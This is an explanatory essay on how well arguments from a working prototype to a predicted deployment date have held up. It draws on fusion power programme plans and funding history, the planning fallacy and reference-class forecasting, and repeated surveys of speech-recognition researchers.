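# The track record of clear-path arguments from prototype to deployed technology

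## What a clear-path argument claims and how its record can be checked

In a clear-path argument, someone points to a working prototype, lists the remaining obstacles, and infers that the technology will be in ordinary use by roughly a certain time. Such arguments appear in engineers' funding proposals, companies' product announcements and governments' energy plans. Enough years have passed to compare these forecasts with what happened in fusion power, speech recognition, expert systems (programs that apply rules collected from human specialists), self-driving cars, reusable rockets and solar cells. The results vary widely. Solar panels are now common, but no fusion plant yet sells electricity.

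The argument also appears in forecasts about AI agents. These are AI systems, usually built on a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text), that choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal, such as finding and fixing a software bug. People who expect agents to take over whole occupations by a given year often infer from impressive demonstrations that routine use will follow.

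### Prototype, pilot and deployment

A supermarket self-checkout till illustrates the stages from prototype to deployment. The till is a prototype when it correctly adds up a basket of tins in the engineers' workshop. It performs the core task under conditions its builders choose, such as using only tins with clean labels. In a pilot, real customers use one till in one shop while an engineer stands by to clear faults. In deployment, the tills are in, say, five hundred shops, where the shops' own staff look after them and customers bring loose onions, torn packets and wine that requires proof of age. The claim should include the number of shops, since a till in five shops is also "in use".

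NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels* divides these stages more finely into nine levels, from research that is only beginning (level 1) through a fully functional prototype (level 6) and a demonstration in space (level 7) to a technology that has flown on a successful mission (level 9). Level 9 is not yet deployment, because one successful mission is far from routine use by people outside the project.

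Some evidence suggests that the starting readiness level matters. The *TRA Guide*, a 2020 manual on readiness assessment from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, compares four products. The Comanche helicopter and an anti-armour munition entered development with technologies at levels 2 to 5. Their costs grew by 101% and 88%, and their schedules slipped by 120% and 62%. A satellite with a solar array at level 6 and a Jaguar car with new controls at level 8 had no overruns. Four products is a very small sample, and GAO adds that the Comanche had other problems, including changes in scope and funding. The manual also warns that an assessment does not measure whether a project will meet its schedule. A readiness level describes a technology's current state, so a clear-path argument needs another basis for its date.

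The scale fits AI awkwardly. Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026), in *RAIL*, point out that AI systems depend on their data, so one that passed every laboratory test may degrade unpredictably in use. Their adapted scale puts pilots at level 7 and reserves level 9 for sustained operation with continuing checks for such degradation. It also has a rule worth applying to any demonstration. When the evidence covers a narrower task than the claim, the assessor must ask what level the evidence supports for the broad claim, and that level is generally lower. For example, a demonstration that a till can read barcodes does not show that it can recognise an onion.

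### The four premises

Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The prototype performs the core task.
2. The remaining obstacles are known.
3. Those obstacles will yield at the expected rate, with the expected resources.
4. People will buy the result, permit it and keep using it.

Whether the premise about the core task holds depends largely on who describes the task. If the till's job is to read barcodes, the workshop demonstration shows that it can do the job. If its job is to charge every customer the right amount with no cashier present, the demonstration shows little, because nobody in the workshop was trying to steal.

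A list of obstacles contains only those that someone thought of, and even a good list does not show how quickly they can be overcome. For example, the Future Combat Systems, a US Army programme of 14 weapon systems joined by a network, had identified 44 critical technologies. GAO reported in 2008, five years and $12 billion into the programme, that 42 of them had not reached maturity halfway through the development schedule. The Army cancelled the programme in 2011, for reasons that included cost and weak oversight as well as engineering.

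Engineering can do least to support the premise that people will buy, permit and use the technology. Theft may cancel out a shop's savings from self-checkout tills, for example, or customers may queue for the cashier anyway.

How a clear-path argument can fail depends on how it is stated. If a dated version ("in routine use by 2005") is wrong, everyone can see that when the date arrives. An undated version ("only engineering problems remain") has no such deadline, so it only grows less believable, and its defenders can always ask for more time. A conditional version applies only if something else happens, as in the US fusion plan of 1976, which tied its dates to levels of funding. If the money never comes, the forecast has not failed, but anyone who repeated the date without the condition has misled people.

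Many forecasts that give a date depend on conditions they don't state. In *Intuitive Prediction*, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) described how experts silently assume normal operating conditions, and say that "all bets are off" if those conditions change. A range of dates built on such assumptions covers only part of the uncertainty, so the actual date falls outside the range too often.

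### The inside view and the outside view

The same report contains an early account of what Kahneman and Tversky called the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take even after long experience of missed schedules. They traced it to an "internal" approach, in which the forecaster thinks about the parts of the project at hand. A building, for example, finishes on time only if no delivery is late, no one strikes and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but with ten independent mishaps at 5% each, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. In the alternative "external" approach, the forecaster asks how long such projects usually take and leaves aside how this one might go wrong. The two approaches are now usually called the inside view and the outside view, and the set of similar past cases is called the reference class.

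The best-known example comes from Kahneman's own career and is described in *Beware the 'inside view'*. In the 1970s, a team in Israel was writing a school textbook on judgment and decision making. After a year it had a detailed outline and a couple of chapters. Kahneman asked everyone to write down privately how long a finished draft would take, and most answers were around two years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, about other teams that had reached the same point. Fox recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. Fox, whose own estimate had been as optimistic as the others, rated the present team slightly below average. The team carried on, and the book took eight years. By then the education ministry had lost interest, and no school ever used the book.

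This was a small clear-path argument. Two finished chapters served as the prototype, the remaining chapters were already listed, and the forecast assumed they would go at the same pace as the finished ones, which happened to be easier. The case is weak evidence for the outside view, though, because Fox's statistics were one person's recollections and Kahneman calls the accuracy of the resulting forecast a fluke. The general argument for the method is that a properly chosen reference class gives a rough estimate, which may show that the inside forecast is far off.

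Kahneman and Tversky did not ask forecasters to throw away what they know about the project. They proposed a correction. Take the average outcome for the reference class, make an intuitive estimate, judge how closely such estimates have tracked outcomes in the past (as a correlation *r*, between 0 for no relation and 1 for a perfect one), and compute:

corrected estimate = class average + *r* × (intuitive estimate − class average)

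In their example, books of a certain type sell 4,000 copies on average, an editor expects a new one to sell 12,000, and *r* is 0.6. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800. The textbook team guessed two years, and the average for its class was about eight. With an *r* of 0.3, chosen only for illustration, the corrected forecast is 6.2 years, which does not account for the chance of never finishing.

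The method has since entered professional practice. *From Nobel Prize to project management* quotes the American Planning Association's 2005 advice that planners use "reference class forecasting" alongside their traditional methods, especially for non-routine projects.

Kahneman and Tversky give the date a novel product will reach the market as one example of a quantity with no obvious reference class, because the past cases look too different from each other. Their remedy is to compare a different quantity, such as percentage overruns instead of costs, which are hard to compare across unlike projects. Similarly, a fusion reactor has little in common with a speech recogniser, but for both we can measure how far the builders' predicted dates were from the actual ones. We still have to choose how broad the reference class should be. A broader class supplies more cases, but they resemble the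 new technology less. Someone who compares AI agents to self-driving cars will start from a different baseline than someone who compares them to solar cells, and no formula determines which of them is right.

### Multiplying the premises

A reader who finds each of the four premises convincing might give each an 80% chance of being true. If the premises are independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41, so the reader should still bet against the conclusion.

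*The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, criticizes this style of reasoning using a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages between Donald Trump and the Republican presidential nomination and gave Trump a 50% chance at each, for an overall chance of about 2%. After Trump had passed four stages, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance that he would pass the other two. Prediction markets put his chance at 74%, and he won the nomination.

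Yudkowsky identifies three errors in estimates that multiply the probabilities of successive stages. Each probability should assume that every earlier stage has succeeded, but people rarely update their beliefs enough to reflect this. There may also be routes to the outcome that skip a stage. Finally, because people avoid extreme probabilities, listing enough stages can push the estimate for almost anything towards zero.

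In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated the chance of AI that does nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They multiplied probabilities for ten steps, each between 16% and 95%, and got 0.4%. They concede that a product of ten probabilities is "almost fated" to be low, and say that they checked for other routes and for improperly conditioned figures. Conditioning on a world on course for such AI raised some of their estimates and lowered others, because they expected chip factories to go up much faster than today but also a higher risk of war and restrictive regulation.

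Multiplying the probabilities is valid as long as each figure is conditional on the ones before. A former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, replied to Yudkowsky's criticism that the top forecasters there used the method all the time. Errors come from the figures being multiplied. The tendency to choose middling probabilities does limited harm with only four premises, but the premises of a clear-path argument tend to be true or false together. A developer with plenty of money clears obstacles faster and can also afford to sell at a loss until customers accept the product. If the first premise has an 80% chance and each later one has a 90% chance given those before it, the product is 58%. If nothing is assumed about how the premises relate, four at 80% each can give anything from 20%, where they never fail together, to 80%, where they always do. The 41%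 that comes from treating them as independent is therefore a poor estimate for any particular technology. The conclusion can still never be more probable than the least probable premise.

### Scoring the record

Once its date has passed, a clear-path argument gets one of four scores. The technology is *on time* if it was deployed by that date, at the scale claimed and using the prototype's method. It is *late* if the same method reached that scale after the date. It *arrived by another method* if people now routinely use a technology that does the same job but came from different work. It has *stalled* if there is still no deployment. A stalled technology may still become a late one, so this score should always include the date it was given. An undated argument cannot be on time or late, and a conditional one is scored only if its condition was met.

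Old forecasts are hard to check even with such a simple rule. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, tried to measure the accuracy of forecasts made ten or more years ahead and could learn little from them. Many were too vague to judge. For example, a 1964 forecast of "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 did not specify how accurate they had to be to count as reliable. Others were precise, such as a 1980 forecast that 400 cities would pass a million people by 2000, but there was no good data to check them against. Forecasters seldom gave probabilities, and there was usually no simple baseline, such as a continued trend, to show whether a correct forecast had been hard to make.

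People also misremember past predictions. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), they commonly exaggerate the early hype about AI. The optimism of the 1950s came from a few prominent people, while others, including Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, were much more cautious. Collecting only the famous wrong predictions makes experts seem wrong more often than they were.

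The record of clear-path arguments can be checked against documents and data produced for some purpose other than telling a good story afterwards. A programme plan fixes dates, steps and budgets before the outcome is known, but it reflects the hopes of people who wanted the money. Repeated surveys show what a whole field expected and how its expectations changed, though not why the field was wrong. Follow-up studies, in which researchers return to installed systems years later, show whether people kept using them but exclude systems that were never installed. A public bet, such as the one made in 2016 on self-driving rides in ten US cities by July 2023, has exact terms and a penalty for being wrong, but it reflects the opinions of only the few people willing to bet. An operating record counts trips, faults and paying customers under ordinary conditions, but only in places where the operator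 has been willing to run the service. Statistical collections cover many technologies and so come closest to a true reference class, although technologies that failed early seldom leave enough data to be included.

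## Dated programme plans: fusion power

Physicists have been trying since the early 1950s to generate electricity from nuclear fusion, the process that powers the sun. Until recently governments paid for nearly all of this work, and they wanted to know when it would succeed. Officials therefore wrote plans with dates and budgets, and some of these plans are now old enough to check. A 1976 US plan is the most worth examining because it gave the cost of meeting each date.

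### From breakeven to a power plant

A fusion reactor has to heat its fuel, usually deuterium and tritium (two heavy forms of hydrogen), to more than 100 million degrees Celsius so that the nuclei collide hard enough to fuse and release energy. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have separated from their nuclei, and it would lose its heat to any wall it touched. Magnetic reactors therefore confine the plasma with magnetic fields. The leading design is the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped device that Soviet physicists developed. Inertial reactors would instead use lasers or particle beams to crush a tiny fuel pellet so quickly that it burns before it flies apart. In both types, about 80% of the energy leaves as fast neutrons, which must heat a surrounding blanket to raise steam for a turbine and also turn lithium in the blanket into more tritium.

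Physicists measure progress by the gain, Q, the fusion power divided by the power that heats the plasma. Scientific breakeven means a Q of 1. Engineering gain is much harder to reach, because the whole plant must produce more electricity than it consumes. Suppose a tokamak's heaters draw 125 megawatts from the grid to deliver 50 megawatts to the plasma, and its turbines convert 40% of all the heat into electricity. At a Q of 1, the plasma yields 100 megawatts of heat and the turbines make 40 megawatts of electricity, so the machine consumes 85 megawatts more than it makes. At a Q of 10, the plasma yields 550 megawatts of heat and the turbines make 220 megawatts of electricity, which leaves 95 to run the magnets and pumps and to sell. In *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*, a history from Congress's research service, Rowberg (2000) writes that an operating reactor needs a Q above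 10. A power plant must also sustain that output for years and sell its electricity at a price that utilities will pay.

### The 1976 plan

The dates come from ERDA's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976). ERDA, the Energy Research and Development Administration, ran US energy research until the Department of Energy (DOE) replaced it in 1977. Because the White House and Congress would decide how much money fusion got, ERDA's planners described five funding paths, which they called Logics. They estimated when each would produce a demonstration reactor, meaning one that makes electricity and that industry could readily scale up to a commercial plant. The costs below are in 1978 dollars and run from 1978 to the reactor's first operation.

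| Path | How the programme would run | Demonstration reactor | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic I | Research continues at an arbitrary level of funding | Perhaps never | None given |
| Logic II | New projects wait until money is available | 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| Logic III | New projects start when the science justifies them | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| Logic IV | Many problems tackled at once, with money a secondary concern | About 1993 | $14.8 billion |
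| Logic V | Every reasonable request met immediately | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

Up to a point, a faster programme would cost less in total, because a slower one would need less each year but would have to pay its staff and run its laboratories for longer. Of the $15.5 billion for Logic III, $9 billion would cover annual running costs, and building the demonstration reactor would take only $1.2 billion. The planners summarised the cost as roughly $15 billion for a reactor between 1993 and 2005, and worked out Logic III in detail as their reference case.

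The plan called for a series of ever larger tokamaks. The Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) at Princeton, which Congress had already approved, would start in mid-1981. The next machine, due in 1985, would test ignition (the point at which fusion keeps the plasma hot without outside heating) or serve as a prototype power reactor. An experimental reactor producing net electricity would run in 1991 and a demonstration reactor in 1998.

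This schedule had almost no slack, and the designers of each machine would have had little chance to learn from the one before. Work on the 1985 machine was to begin in 1979, two years before TFTR was due to run. Work on the 1991 machine was to begin in 1985 and work on the demonstration reactor in 1991, each in the year its predecessor was due to start up.

The planners said openly that the dates also depended on results. They listed 21 areas in which the programme had to succeed, 4 in physics and 17 in engineering, ranging from control of impurities in the plasma to plant maintenance. They planned to review the tokamak in 1979 and rate its physics and its engineering as good, fair or poor. With the same Logic III funding, they projected a demonstration reactor in 1995 if the review was optimistic and in 2005 if it was pessimistic. The 1998 date therefore depended on adequate progress as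 well as money, though later accounts usually mention only the money.

After a demonstration reactor, private manufacturers would still have had to design commercial plants and find buyers before fusion power was deployed. GAO's *Fusion* (1979), an audit of the programme, reported that DOE officials expected significant amounts of commercial fusion energy only between 2025 and 2050. So by the government's estimates, in 1976 a working reactor was about 20 years away and routine use was about half a century away.

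### What Congress paid

The administration chose a slower pace than Logic III. The congressional committee in charge of atomic energy objected and added money, but in constant dollars the fusion budget peaked in fiscal year 1977, which began three months after the plan came out. The next table compares two of the planned paths with what Congress appropriated, using the figures in Rowberg converted to millions of 1978 dollars.

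| Fiscal year | Logic II | Logic III | Appropriated | Share of Logic III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 303 | 410 | 325 | 79% |
| 1982 | 403 | 755 | 322 | 43% |
| 1988 | 572 | 879 | 190 | 22% |
| 1995 | 600 | 1,041 | 168 | 16% |
| 1998 | 683 | 654 | 99 | 15% |

Appropriations from 1978 to 1998 totalled about $4.5 billion, which was 29% of the cost of Logic III and 41% of what Logic II, the slower path, required by 1998.

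The Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980 called for an engineering test machine by 1990 and a working demonstration plant by 2000, as Rowberg recounts. *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (Dean 2004) describes it as a "$20 billion, 20-year" effort. The Act recommended doubling the budget in real terms within seven years. President Carter signed it in October, just before he lost the election, but Congress never appropriated the money, and seven years later the budget was about a third smaller in real terms.

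The forecasts had lengthened by 1984, when DOE was telling Congress that practical fusion power was 40 to 50 years away. In 1990 a panel advised the department to aim for a demonstration plant in 2025, assuming that the budget would roughly double to $620 million by 1996. The 1996 budget was $244 million. DOE's strategic plan of that year, as quoted by Fusion Energy Base, a website about the fusion industry, gives the cut from the year before as 32%. The appropriations in Rowberg give a slightly larger fall, from $373 million. DOE turned its energy programme into a science programme with no target date. Congress also had TFTR shut down, and in 1998 it ended US participation in the International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor (ITER), a larger tokamak that several governments were designing together.

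### Does the missing money excuse the missed date?

Formally it does. ERDA's date for Logic III was a conditional forecast, the condition was not met, and so the forecast gets no score.

Only Logic I, under which the government would fund research at whatever level it chose, resembles what happened after 1996. The planners warned that a practical fusion power system might never be built at that pace, and nobody has built one so far. Most sceptics of fusion would have agreed with that warning, so it is not evidence that the planners could correctly predict when a reactor would be built.

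Fusion researchers' own histories make the funding defence more strongly. Dean is the bluntest. In *Fifty years of U.S. fusion research*, he blames a "weak-willed government" for not funding a technology that he says had been ready for engineering development for over 20 years. Dean chaired the task force that planned the 1976 programme, so he is not a neutral witness, but others agree on much of the history. *Reflections on Fusion's History and Implications for Fusion's Future* (Conn, 1999) traces each large rise or fall in US fusion budgets to outside events, such as the 1973 oil shock, the fall in oil prices a decade later and the end of the Cold War. Good laboratory results never produced a lasting increase on their own. Analysts who assessed fusion for Congress in 1987 likewise attributed the falling budgets to a loss of urgency about energy, and said the programme's technical performance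 had not been poor.

None of this shows that the money would have produced a reactor by 1998. The best reason for doubt is that fusion forecasts were already failing while the budget was growing. In the 1950s some people predicted a demonstration reactor within ten years. Temming's *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn’t delivered clean energy* reprints a 1968 forecast by the fusion researcher David J. Rose, who thought that full-scale development could begin within five years and that fusion might reach the power grid 20 to 30 years after that, or by about 2003 at the latest. Rose hedged the forecast with "could" and "might", but no fusion plant was supplying the grid in 2003, and none has since.

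In 1970 the Atomic Energy Commission told Congress that it would prove the scientific feasibility of magnetic fusion by 1980. In 1973 it reported that the programme was slightly ahead of schedule and would reach scientific breakeven in the late 1970s. By 1979 the date had moved to the mid-1980s. GAO concluded that past predictions of breakeven had been too optimistic. Forecasts for inertial fusion had also slipped, from 1978 to between 1984 and 1988. Lack of funding would be a poor excuse for the delay in magnetic fusion, because the programme's budget grew about sixfold in real terms between 1970 and 1979 and Congress repeatedly gave it more than it asked for. The Commission's 1980 date did depend on adequate funding, but nobody had defined "adequate", so its defenders could still claim that the condition was not met.

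TFTR offers a closer test, because Congress did fund it. The 1976 plan had it starting in mid-1981, but it started in December 1982, so it took about 28% longer than planned, counting from the date of the plan. If the whole programme had been fully funded and had overrun by the same proportion, the demonstration reactor would have come in about 2004. This is only a rough illustration, and probably an optimistic one, since building a tokamak is easier than getting the intended performance out of it. Officials had expected TFTR to reach breakeven, and it never did. Dean writes that TFTR and its two large rivals in England and Japan reached conditions "approximating" breakeven, but according to Rowberg, the best Q any of them had achieved with deuterium and tritium by 2000 was about 0.6.

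Alternatives to the tokamak did worse. ERDA's planners had sketched plans for a demonstration reactor by 2004 based on magnetic mirrors, which trap plasma in a long tube, and another by 2007 based on the theta pinch, which squeezes plasma with a fast magnetic pulse. According to Conn, officials closed the theta pinch programme after discouraging results. DOE spent nearly $400 million on a large mirror machine and cancelled it as soon as it was finished, partly because the budget could not cover both it and TFTR, and partly because smaller mirror machines had fallen short of expectations. More money might have kept the programmes going, but it would not have changed the experimental results.

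In 1979 GAO's auditors also thought it "premature" to assume that researchers had identified all the problems, because parts of the programme were still basic research. They were disputing one of the four premises of a clear-path argument, that the remaining obstacles are known. By 1987 the analysts advising Congress were more confident that researchers had identified most of the engineering challenges, but they still expected at least three more decades of work before anyone could demonstrate a prototype commercial reactor.

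The defenders' argument also treats funding and progress as separate, but they were linked. Fusion Energy Base attributes the 1996 cut partly to the drive in Congress to balance the budget and partly to the realisation that reaching fusion energy through the tokamak would be too expensive with 1990s technology. Rowberg likewise connects the shrinking support to a growing belief that success was much further off than people had hoped in the 1970s. To that extent, funding fell because the forecast already looked wrong. Probably the strongest defence of the planners is Rowberg's view that, with full funding, a demonstration plant might have run on roughly the planned schedule.

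A dated plan is good evidence of what officials promised, at what price and on what assumptions, but it can't show what would have happened if Congress had funded it. The only available evidence on that question is indirect and comes from fusion projects that got most of the money they needed.

### Projects that got their money

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California fires a giant laser at fuel pellets. The nuclear weapons budget paid for it. Conn explains that the government approved it after the United States stopped testing weapons underground in 1992, because the laser would let scientists study similar physics in the laboratory. In 2004 Dean wrote that the aim was to ignite a pellet in about 2010. The laboratory did so in December 2022, when a pellet released 3.15 megajoules after the laser delivered 2.05 megajoules to the target,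 a gain of about 1.5. A shot in April 2025 released 8.6 megajoules from 2.08, a gain of about 4.

NIF reached scientific breakeven about 12 years late, with funding from Congress. It is nowhere near engineering gain, because its lasers draw about 300 megajoules from the grid for each shot and the best shot returned about 3% of that as heat, before any conversion to electricity. A power plant would also have to fire several times a second, while NIF's lasers have to cool for hours between full-power shots. Headlines about "net energy" leave out these limits, which do not count against NIF's builders because they never meant it to be a power plant.

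ITER is the nearest thing to the big tokamak that the 1976 planners wanted to have by 1985. It grew out of the 1985 summit between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. The partners were due to decide on construction in 1998 but postponed the decision. In 2006 the partners, which again included the United States, signed an agreement to build the machine in France and expected it to start in 2016. In 2018 Temming reported a start date of 2025. In 2024 ITER's managers presented a schedule in which research operations start in 2034 and deuterium-tritium operation starts in 2039. The goal is a Q of 10, meaning 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, but ITER will not generate electricity.

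ITER's opening date thus slipped 18 years in the 18 years after the agreement, although governments kept paying for construction. This weakens the claim that only money stood between the 1976 planners and their reactor. The comparison is imperfect because seven partners share the manufacture of ITER's parts, partly so that each gains industrial experience, and a single government in a hurry would not have organised the work this way. But some of the delay came from faulty components and regulators' questions, and the planners' schedule had almost no slack to absorb such problems.

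Private companies have since made their own clear-path arguments. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is building a tokamak called SPARC with a new kind of superconducting magnet. In a tokamak of a given size, fusion power rises roughly with the fourth power of the magnetic field, so doubling the field gives about 16 times the power. The company infers that a much smaller and cheaper machine than ITER can reach breakeven. This inference is stronger than most arguments of this kind because it relies on decades of tokamak data, though none of the machines that produced the data exceeded breakeven.

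In 2021 Commonwealth Fusion Systems raised $1.8 billion and expected SPARC to produce net energy by 2025. By 2025 it had moved the date to 2027. Lack of money is a weak explanation for the delay, since the company had raised what it said it needed. In *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, a post on the company's own blog, Shankland (2026) acknowledges that only one machine has achieved net fusion energy and predicts that SPARC will be the next. The delay does not seem to have deterred investors. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) announced another $1 billion in July, for a total of $4 billion, and World Nuclear News, in *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026), calls it the largest single round for any fusion company since the one in 2021. The total is about a tenth of what Logic III would have cost in 2000 dollars, and a smaller share after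 adjusting for inflation since then.

Helion, a company in Washington state, is developing a pulsed fusion machine that fires two rings of plasma into each other and squeezes them with magnets. It hopes to draw electricity directly from the expanding plasma, without a steam turbine. In 2021 Helion said its Polaris prototype would demonstrate net electricity in 2024. Polaris had barely begun operating by the end of that year, so this target was also missed. In 2023 Helion agreed to supply Microsoft with fusion electricity from 2028.

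As of December 2026, no fusion plant sells electricity, and fusion power counts as stalled under the scoring rule for clear-path arguments. Helion's target date for supplying Microsoft with electricity is two years away, and Commonwealth Fusion Systems plans to open its first power plant, in Virginia, in the early 2030s. Neither company made its date conditional on a stated level of funding, so anyone can score these forecasts when they fall due.

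## Repeated surveys of researchers: speech recognition

Researchers in speech recognition (turning spoken words into text by computer) were asked the same questions five times between 1997 and 2021 about when their goals would be met, whereas fusion planners gave dates only once, while they were asking for money. The researchers' answers show whether the goals came closer over time or kept receding. People now dictate messages to their phones, so we can also compare the forecasts with a technology that reached the public.

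### Pierce's letter and McCarthy's reply

Researchers disagreed about whether speech recognition was making progress before the surveys began. In 1969 John Pierce, a senior research executive at Bell Laboratories, attacked the field in a letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. Pierce had supervised the team that developed the transistor and chaired the committee whose 1966 report led the US government to stop funding machine translation. *Fred Jelinek* (Liberman, 2010), an obituary of a leading speech researcher, quotes the letter at length.

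Pierce argued mainly that listeners do not pick out every sound or word, but have a general sense of what a conversation is about and guess much of the rest. *Whither Speech Recognition?* (Furui, 2015) retells one of his examples, in which a native English speaker on a noisy train can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner cannot. Pierce concluded that nobody could build a general "phonetic typewriter" without giving it intelligence and a knowledge of language comparable to a native speaker's. Existing machines could recognise a small vocabulary from a few speakers about 95% of the time, but he saw no economic use for them because keyboards already worked well enough.

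He was harsher about the researchers, writing that most of them behaved like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers" and built elaborate systems that failed in obscure ways and taught nobody anything. He thought the funding continued because the subject was glamorous.

John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", drafted a reply that November. He agreed that typing out speech in standard English often requires understanding, that experimenters' results were often obscure, and that 95% accuracy on 100 words was not good enough. But he argued that nobody yet knew how much speech a machine could transcribe from sounds and grammar alone, and that a rough transcript might still be useful to a human reader. He added that taking commands is easier for a machine than taking dictation, because only certain commands are meaningful, and that the potential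 gain was large, since most people talk four to ten times as fast as they type.

McCarthy then made a small clear-path argument of his own. He suggested that speech might become economically useful for limited jobs, such as controlling a shared computer, given computers ten times faster, a screen that showed speakers what the machine had recognised, and a few more years of improvements to the programs. Arthur Samuel, who had written an early program that learned to play draughts, questioned the link between typing and understanding that Pierce relied on. In *The Case for the Voice Typewriter* (1973), he argued that understanding speech is much harder than transcribing it.

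Pierce's view prevailed among funders. According to Liberman, most US companies and academics either stayed out of the field or worked on very limited problems, such as recognising single words from one familiar speaker. Bell Laboratories stopped its research for several years. At IBM, however, Fred Jelinek began work on general dictation in 1972, and his group answered Pierce's complaint about method by comparing programs on the same recordings, using a score fixed in advance. From 1986 DARPA, the US military's research agency, made competing laboratories do the same, and Liberman credits these shared tests with letting many small improvements accumulate over decades. Pierce was right that general speech recognition was a long way off, but engineers could make progress without waiting for the science of language.

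### Five surveys at one workshop

In 1976 Raj Reddy of Carnegie Mellon University predicted that it would be possible within ten years to build a $20,000 system for connected speech, in which the speaker does not pause between words. Huang, Baker and Reddy acknowledge in *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* (2014) that this took longer than he projected, though the systems cost far less. The first commercial dictation program for such speech, Dragon NaturallySpeaking, went on sale in April 1997, eleven years after Reddy's date. IBM released a competitor in June.

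While the field was this hopeful, Roger Moore of the University of Sheffield surveyed attendees of a workshop that speech researchers hold every two years. He gave them twelve statements about the future and asked them to write down the year in which each would come true, or an X for "never". The answers were so gloomy that the attendees agreed not to publish them, for fear of what funding agencies might think. Moore repeated the survey six years later and published both sets of answers in *Results from a Survey of Attendees at ASRU 1997 and 2003* (Moore, 2005). *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* (Moore and Marxer, 2023) combines all five rounds of the survey. The table gives its combined results for the original twelve statements.

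| Survey | Respondents | Median year | Years ahead | "Never" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 81 | 2010 | 13 | 17% |
| 2003 | 105 | 2020 | 17 | 22% |
| 2009 | 127 | 2028 | 19 | 28% |
| 2015 | 61 | 2025 | 10 | 17% |
| 2021 | 21 | 2030 | 9 | 2% |

If the researchers had been right on average, the predicted dates would have come six years closer with each survey. Instead, in the 12 years from 1997 to 2009, the median date moved 18 years further off. In the first two surveys, the most common answers were about ten years ahead, which Moore interpreted as a habit of placing hard problems at a fixed distance in the future. One respondent in 1997 answered every statement with "in 10 years" and said this forecast had been valid 25 years earlier and would be for the next 25. Around 1990, someone asked Sadaoki Furui, who spent his career in the field, how long machines would take to match human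 listeners, and he asked for another 20 years. Twenty-five years later, he judged that they were still well short.

After 2009 the pattern reversed. Over the next 12 years the median date moved by only two years, and the "never" answers almost disappeared. The 2021 round is weak evidence for this because only 21 people replied, although many attended the online workshop, so one respondent is about 5% of the sample. The published percentages correspond to roughly six "never" answers, five of them to two half-serious statements, that speech research would become unnecessary and that people would miss work because they were hoarse from talking to machines. Different people also answered each time, and optimists may have been readier to reply. But the reversal does not depend on the 2021 round, because the distance to the median date had already fallen from 19 years to 10 in 2015, when 61 people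 replied.

Respondents also favored round numbers. Moore and Marxer (2016), in *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology*, an earlier report under the same title, found that answers peaked at 2050 in each of the first four surveys. A median of 2050 may therefore mean little more than "not soon". A few answers were jokes, such as the year 10,000 for the end of speech research. These badly distort a mean (the mean answer in the 1997 survey was 2056) but hardly move a median.

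### Two milestones, and two famous predictions

The twelve statements covered very different goals, so it helps to follow two of them separately. One was that more than half of new PCs would have dictation on them, "either at purchase or shortly after". The other was that speech recognition would be as accurate as the average human transcriber.

| Survey | Dictation on most new PCs | "Never" | Accuracy of a human transcriber | "Never" |
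|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 2000 | 0% | 2020 | 9% |
| 2003 | 2010 | 15% | 2030 | 19% |
| 2009 | 2015 | 6% | 2035 | 19% |
| 2015 | 2016 | 3% | 2030 | 4% |
| 2021 | 2020 | 0% | 2030 | 0% |

In 1997, when two dictation programs had just gone on sale, none of the researchers surveyed doubted that dictation would spread to most PCs, and their median forecast was that this would take three years. By the researchers' own later estimate, it took until 2020. *Speech Trends and Predictions, or Do We Need Text?* (Price, 1998) describes the gap between the product and the forecast. Recognisers worked reasonably well for careful speakers in fairly quiet rooms, but even a little noise could severely degrade their performance.

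The wording was also loose. A PC might "have" dictation because the manufacturer installed it or because its owner used it, and the 1997 attendees were much surer of the first than the second. In 2015 the answers ranged from 2002 to 2050, so the experts can't all have interpreted the milestone the same way.

Human accuracy was forecast to be 23 years away in 1997, 26 in 2009 and 9 in 2021. Researchers usually measure accuracy by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words in the correct transcript. In 2017 a group at Microsoft announced that its system had matched human transcribers on recorded telephone conversations. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) reports error rates of 5.9% for the people and 5.8% for the machine on one set of recordings, and 11.3% and 11% on a harder set. Four years after the announcement,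 the surveyed researchers still did not expect human accuracy until 2030. Presumably most of them did not think that matching people on two sets of phone calls satisfied the survey's statement.

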